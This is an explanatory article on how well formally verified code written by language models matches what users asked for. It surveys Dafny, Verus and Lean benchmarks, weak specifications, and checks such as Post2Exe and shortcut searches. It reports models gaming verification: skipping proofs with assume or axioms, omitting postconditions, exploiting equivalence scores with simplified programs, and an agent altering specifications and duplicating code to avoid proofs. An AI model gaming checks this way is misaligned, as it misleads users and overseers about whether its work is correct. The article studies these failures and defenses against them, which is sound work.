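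Dasu and colleagues also found nine bugs in the C programs, and developers have fixed eight. One program, filetop, always copied 4,096 bytes when it read a file name, however short the name was. The extra bytes could reveal kernel memory to users. The kernel's checker had accepted all nine programs.

To allow for such repairs, Heimdall normally requires equivalence only when every call to the kernel succeeds, and it treats uninitialised memory as zero. The proofs therefore don't cover what the Rust program does after a failed call. Dasu and colleagues can switch these conditions off to look for bugs, but the Rust program may then fail the equivalence check where it is safer than the original.

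R2C2 also needs restrictions on the inputs. Kim and colleagues chose them by hand for each program, for example that an integer isn't negative or that a list isn't empty. Without them, the tool could report differences on inputs the program was never meant to receive. But a wrong restriction can hide a real error. If someone assumed that `x` is never negative, replacing `x / 2` with a right shift would pass verification, even though the new program would give the wrong answer for −1.

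## How often does verified code do what was asked?

When a model writes new code from a plain-language request, no older program exists to serve as the specification, so someone has to write one, and often the model does. In one test of a system that works this way, 11% to 15% of the fully verified programs failed hidden tests. On one of the two benchmarks, more than half of the verified programs that passed the hidden tests had a specification that failed a further check.

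### Three wrong programs that Dafny accepts

Suppose a user asks for the largest number in a non-empty list. In Dafny, a complete specification needs two conditions, which a *predicate* can combine under one name:

```dafny
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, m: int) {
  m in nums &&
  forall k :: 0 <= k < |nums| ==> nums[k] <= m
}
```

A specification for finding the largest number in a list must require that the result is in the list and that no element is larger. Without the first condition, a program could pass verification by returning a number bigger than anything in the list, and without the second, by returning the first element.

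This program is wrong, but Dafny accepts it:

```dafny
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
{
  m := 0;
}
```

If a method has no `ensures` line, Dafny has nothing to prove about its result. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of failure to show how little acceptance can mean. In one example, `MaxCorrect` requires only that m ≥ 0, so the postcondition still holds when the program returns 0 instead of 7 for the list [5, 3, 7].

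A model can also keep the full specification and skip the proof with `assume`, as in the earlier example of `Sum`:

```dafny
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, m)
{
  m := 0;
  assume {:axiom} MaxCorrect(nums, m);
}
```

### Accepted programs without a postcondition

Vempaty and colleagues reran Li and colleagues' Dafny-to-Python pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7 instead of Claude Sonnet 3.5. The model wrote ten programs for each task in three Python benchmarks. The researchers then checked whether each accepted program had a postcondition, and whether that postcondition used a predicate or function from the separate specification file.

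| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs written | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs whose postcondition refers to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Accepted programs that passed the tests, out of those that ran | 93.5% | 65.4% | 61.6% |

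The prompt probably explains most of this. It contains an example method from Li and colleagues' paper that has test cases written as `expect` statements but no postcondition. Dafny assumes during verification that `expect` statements hold, and checks them only when the program runs. Verification therefore shows, for instance, that the program always finishes and never reads outside a list, but not that it returns the right answer. If Claude Sonnet 3.5 followed the example in the same way, many of the 144 HumanEval programs that Li and colleagues counted as verified also lacked a postcondition.

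Vempaty and colleagues caution that a missing reference doesn't prove a specification empty. A postcondition such as `r == 2 * x`, written directly in the method, is meaningful but fails their check, while a named predicate that is true for every input passes. The 5.3% is therefore easier to interpret than the 1.9%, because a program with no postcondition can't have a proof that its result is right.

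Programs with a postcondition passed the tests less often than those without one (80.2% against 94.2% on HumanEval). The model may have written more specifications for harder tasks, so this doesn't show that writing them makes code worse.

### Fully verified programs that fail tests

Vempaty and colleagues also tested VCG, their own Dafny-based system. VCG rejects any component whose postcondition doesn't refer to the specification. In this experiment, it compiled the Dafny code into Rust. A program counts as fully verified if every component has an accepted proof.

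| | MBPP-Rust | VeriContest, LeetCode problems |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2,080 | 6,870 |
| Fully verified | 1,080 | 1,545 |
| Fully verified but failed hidden tests | 124 (11.48%) | 229 (14.82%) |

A specification that misses part of the request can cause such a failure, but so can other problems. Dafny's compiler may have translated the program incorrectly, the code that joins the components or converts their inputs may contain a bug, the benchmark's expected answer may be wrong, or the program may have run out of time or memory. Vempaty and colleagues don't separate these causes, so the table doesn't give the share of wrong specifications. Resource limits alone could account for many failures, since they caused every failure when Breen and colleagues tested their verified programs.

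A program can also be correct when its specification is wrong. On VeriContest, 1,316 programs were fully verified and passed the tests. Vempaty and colleagues compared the programs' preconditions with the benchmark's and ran the postconditions on right and wrong outputs. 535 programs (40.7%) passed both checks. The other 781 may well work, but their proofs don't establish what the task required. VCG produced a correct specification, program and proof in 7.79% of all attempts.

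Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, found a similar gap on a larger scale. They had four systems and five language models generate Verus contracts and proofs for 762 tasks, producing 13,716 results. They then tested whether each contract was trivial, whether it handled right and wrong outputs correctly, and whether it was provably equivalent to a reference contract. Only 42.3% of the results that Verus accepted passed all three checks.

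In one task, the code must return a shortest list from a collection of lists. A generated contract required the result to have the minimum length but did not require it to come from the collection, so the contract allows the answer [9] for the collection {[1, 2], [3]}.

The tests rejected 23.6% of the accepted results. Of those that passed the tests, Verus proved 63.2% equivalent to the reference. The rest aren't all wrong, because a failed proof doesn't show that two contracts differ, and the reference itself may be faulty. Wang and colleagues examined 61 suspicious reference contracts and judged 36 probably defective. When they repaired one of these, 10 of the 11 generated contracts that had failed against it became equivalent.

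### Running a specification on right and wrong outputs

A postcondition is a logical formula that a verifier normally analyzes without running. *VeriContest* uses Post2Exe to translate Verus postconditions into ordinary Rust code that can be run. The translated postcondition should accept every correct output and reject every incorrect one. For the list [5, 3, 7], the postcondition m ≥ 0, where m is the output, accepts the correct answer 7 but also accepts 0, so it is too weak.

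The hard part is finding wrong outputs that a careless specification might accept. VeriContest used a language model to write five subtly broken versions of each correct program, then used a tool that makes small changes to code, such as swapping an operator. It recorded the wrong outputs of these programs and added others by altering correct outputs directly. Problems have a median of 268.5 correct cases and 2,610 incorrect ones.

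In one problem, the program must return the first and last position of a number in a sorted array, or −1 for both if the number is absent. The original postcondition accepted [−9, −8] because it did not require each position to be either −1 or non-negative.

Post2Exe could translate 854 of the benchmark's 1,006 postconditions and found 60 that were too weak. Experts reviewed the other 152 by hand and found 13 more. The developers corrected 132 specifications in total, or 13.1% of the benchmark, including those with errors found at other stages. A coding agent had drafted most of the specifications, and people had reviewed them.

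Another corrected specification was for a task about using up tomato and cheese slices in two kinds of burger. It required that a solution exist *if* the program returned two numbers, so a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it. The developers changed "if" to "if and only if".

Models write correct code more often than correct specifications. In VeriContest's revised results, with one attempt per problem, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems and a correct specification for 57.2%. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 95.4% and 27.2%. GPT-5.5 got the specification, code and proof all correct for 6.8% of the problems.

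Models do better when they can run the verifier and revise. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 581 specification tasks from the programming site Codeforces. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8%, and the other frontier models on 51.1% to 57.8%. The tests included "hacks", inputs that competitors designed to break each other's programs. The hacks exposed errors that the official tests missed, and measured success fell as the researchers added more tests, so even 77.8% may be too high. A language model used as a judge missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught.

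Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the possible errors with a search for the leftmost position of a number in a sorted array, where −1 means that it is absent:

| Error in the specification | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Requires each element to be larger than the last | Excludes valid arrays with repeated numbers |
| Doesn't require the array to be sorted | Demands correct results for invalid inputs |
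| Doesn't allow the answer −1 | Rejects a correct answer |
| Accepts any position where the number occurs | Allows a wrong answer |

The second and third errors can make a correct program impossible to verify. The user will at least notice, because the proof fails. The first and fourth can let a wrong program pass.

### Comparing two specifications

Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, turn these ideas into definitions. Let P and Q be the intended precondition and postcondition, and P̂ and Q̂ the generated ones. The generated specification is *sound* if, for every input x and output y,

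P(x) → P̂(x) and P(x) ∧ Q̂(x, y) → Q(x, y).

The first part ensures that the program has to handle every intended input, and the second that the postcondition allows only correct outputs. A sound specification therefore accepts no wrong program. It is *complete* if the reverse conditions hold:

P̂(x) → P(x) and P(x) ∧ Q(x, y) → Q̂(x, y).

In VERINA, a complete specification accepts every correct program. VerusEval uses "sound" and "complete" the same way, but VeriContest swaps them, so a postcondition that VeriContest calls "incomplete" is one that VERINA calls "unsound".

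One VERINA task is to delete the element at position k from an array of length n. Positions start at 0, so the precondition is k < n. A generated precondition of k < n − 1 is unsound because the program could fail on the last element. A precondition of k < n + 1 is incomplete because it requires a result for a position that doesn't exist.

VERINA's evaluator first tries to prove each condition. If it can't, it looks for a counterexample among the benchmark's tests and automatically generated inputs. If it finds none, it reports only that the condition might hold. OpenAI's o3, the best model in the 2025 study, wrote sound and complete specifications for 52.3% of the 189 tasks with one attempt per task.

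### Checking without a reference

Outside a benchmark, nobody has a reference specification to compare with. Zeng, Che and colleagues (2025), in *VeriEquivBench*, instead check whether the specification fully describes the code. Suppose a method `Max(a, b)` returns the larger of two numbers, but its postcondition requires only that the result be at least a. The test is itself a Dafny program, shown here in a slightly simplified form:

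```dafny
method TestContract(a: int, b: int)
{
  var allowed: int := *;
  assume allowed >= a;
  var actual := Max(a, b);
  assert actual == allowed;
}
```

The `*` stands for an arbitrary value, and the next line restricts it to values that the postcondition allows. The program then calls `Max` and asserts that the result equals this value. Dafny uses only the contract to determine what the call can return, so it can prove the assertion only if the contract allows exactly one result for each input. This contract allows many results for a = 1 and b = 2, including 2 and 5, because both are at least 1. The assertion therefore fails, and the specification doesn't receive the *equivalence score*.

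Many specifications in older benchmarks also fail this test. The share of examples that pass is 76.2% in DafnySynthesis, 61.3% in CloverBench and 43.1% in DafnyBench. Models now reach acceptance rates above 90% on DafnyBench, but Zeng and colleagues note that its specifications were never meant to be complete. A high acceptance rate there shows that a model is good at writing proofs, but not that the programs do everything a user might want.

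The score wrongly rejects specifications that allow several correct answers, such as "return any shortest list". It can also pass a wrong program if the specification contains the same mistake. For example, a method that returns the first element of a list, with a postcondition requiring the first element, would pass even if the user had asked for the largest.

Models exploited this second weakness. On 300 newly generated tasks, the best model (GPT-5) produced matching code and specifications for only 2.65% within four attempts. Many of these solutions were simplified programs that didn't do what the task required. Zeng and colleagues therefore also translate the specification back into plain language so the user can compare it with the request.

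The same risk arises whenever a model writes a specification for code it can see. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested this by giving models incorrect C programs along with the requirements. The verifier accepted some of the incorrect programs against the generated specifications, usually because the model had followed the faulty code, not because it had written too weak a condition.

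*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) also includes the request in its comparisons. The tool takes a program, its formal annotations and a plain-language description, and makes six checks, one in each direction between each pair. Dafny checks the code against the annotations. For the other five checks, a language model is given one item and reconstructs another, and the tool compares the result with the original. If the annotations of `Max` required only that m ≥ 0, a model given only those annotations would be unlikely to write code that finds the largest number, so Clover would probably reject the program.

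With GPT-4, Clover accepted 87% of the correct examples in a set of textbook programs and none of the deliberately incorrect ones. It also found six incorrect programs in a human-written collection of 50. But some of its comparisons rely on a language model's judgement, and the model could misread an ambiguous description the same way every time. The textbook programs are also far simpler than most software.

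### Blocking shortcuts

None of these comparisons would necessarily detect a skipped proof. Breen and colleagues' system, AxDafny, therefore searches the text of each program before running Dafny. It requires every original `requires` and `ensures` clause to be present, and rejects four ways of avoiding a proof:

| Dafny construct | Effect |
|---|---|
| `assume` | Treats a statement as true at one point in the program |
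| `{:axiom}` | Accepts a declaration or statement without proof |
| `{:verify false}` | Switches off verification for part of the program |
| `{:extern}` | Trusts code written outside Dafny |

AxDafny's specifications come from the benchmark, so their quality depends on a separate review. The review flagged 14 of 250 for correction, and Breen and colleagues revised them before testing any models.

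VeriContest runs Verus with the `--no-cheating` option, which forbids similar commands. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, agents may fill in only the proof, and the theorem must stay byte-for-byte identical. Lean also lists every axiom a proof depends on, and the system rejects proofs that use any beyond Lean's three standard ones.

In *Are we formal proofs yet?*, Spiwack (2026) had an agent write and verify a small SAT solver in Rocq. The agent altered specifications, assumed lemmas instead of proving them, and once duplicated the whole program to avoid proving that a rewritten version was correct.

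The next table shows the results of applying the checks to four wrong versions of `Max`, assuming that the last three use a named predicate and that the tests include suitable outputs.

| Wrong version of `Max` | Postcondition refers to the specification | Postcondition tested on outputs | Equivalence score | Search for shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns 0, no postcondition | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
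| Returns 0, requires only m ≥ 0 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| Returns 0, full postcondition, proof skipped | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Returns the first element and requires the first element | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |

None of the checks rejects all four programs. Running the programs on the list [5, 3, 7] would expose all four, because none returns 7. Ordinary tests are therefore still useful after a proof, especially if somebody writes them from the request without looking at the specification.

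### What else has to be right

Even with the right specification and no shortcuts, verified code depends on software and assumptions that the proof doesn't cover, including the verifier, the compiler and the model of the processor. Calls to outside libraries add another risk, because somebody usually has to state what the library does without proving it.

If a project proves facts about a translated copy of a program, as the CPython project does, the translation must also be correct. The Lean-backed verifier translates Rust into Lean, and its developers tested the translation by running 105 of the translated programs on 19,555 cases. Every output matched that of the original program. For 27 of the 1,007 problems, they had to rewrite part of the code or specification first, for example by storing text as bytes, and they provided tests or arguments to show that the meaning was unchanged.

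The risk is greater when a language model writes the translation. Tolmach and Klaus describe a study, SysMoBench, in which Claude was asked for a formal model of Etcd, a database that uses the Raft protocol to keep several computers in agreement. Claude more or less reproduced the model from the original Raft paper. Its answer passed the automatic checks but had little to do with Etcd's code. Formal models written by frontier language models scored close to 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the system they were meant to describe.

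Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that even proofs about compiled programs leave a great deal to be taken on trust. Keles recommends replacing the phrase "formally verified software" with "verified X properties of Y" and listing everything the proof assumes.

### Have cheap proofs only moved the difficulty?

Tolmach and Klaus think the main difficulty is shifting to specifications and models. A proof helps only if it proves the right property, so for a queue shared by several threads, somebody has to decide whether the goal is memory safety, a particular order of items or a guarantee that no thread waits forever. They must also decide whether memory allocation can fail and which operations other threads can interrupt.

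In one study of mathematical formalization, a model had to formalize the false claim "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51", in which the right value is 45. The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim became provable. Similarly, if no input can satisfy a program's precondition, the program can be verified even when its code is wrong.

Recent results on VeriContest support their view, at least for short programs. GPT-5.5 had proved 14% of the problems in one attempt. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems for the benchmark's 1,007 problems in Lean, at a median cost of $1.20 each. Better feedback explains part of the difference, because Opus could submit each proof up to 40 times and run Lean freely in between. But Opus also proved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs in Verus, with up to ten attempts. The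 specifications for these problems already existed, and the developers say they don't yet know how well the method works when somebody has to write the specifications from scratch.

Spiwack's experience with the SAT solver supports this. The solver's specification was simple, but the invariant needed to prove it was about 50 lines long, and his first version was wrong. He estimates he could have written the program by hand in less time, though not with a proof. This was a single small project by an expert in formal proofs.

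The opposing argument is that formalizing code is useful even without a complete specification. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, reported that Claude Opus 5.5 formalized the company's Agent SDK and proposed 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs, after a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs are real and call this an excellent way to find them. Keles points out that a bug report is also easier to trust than a proof, because a person can check it without understanding the formal model. But finding bugs doesn't show that the code has no others.

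Some properties also need little or no new specification. "This program never crashes" means the same thing for a parser and an image library, which let Anthropic and Theorem derive their no-crash theorems from existing fuzz tests. A translated program can use the original as its specification. In these cases, making proofs easier to produce helps directly, but the guarantee is limited. For example, a version of `Max` that always returns 0 would satisfy a no-crash theorem despite giving wrong answers.

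So the disagreement is partly about which properties people need. One short specification can cover many programs if people only need to rule out crashes or preserve old behaviour. But if users want a new program to do what they asked, someone has to work out what that means for that program, and for some parts there may be no precise answer. Spiwack found no useful specification for his solver's parser or command-line interface, and Keles expects the same difficulty with most software that people interact with directly.
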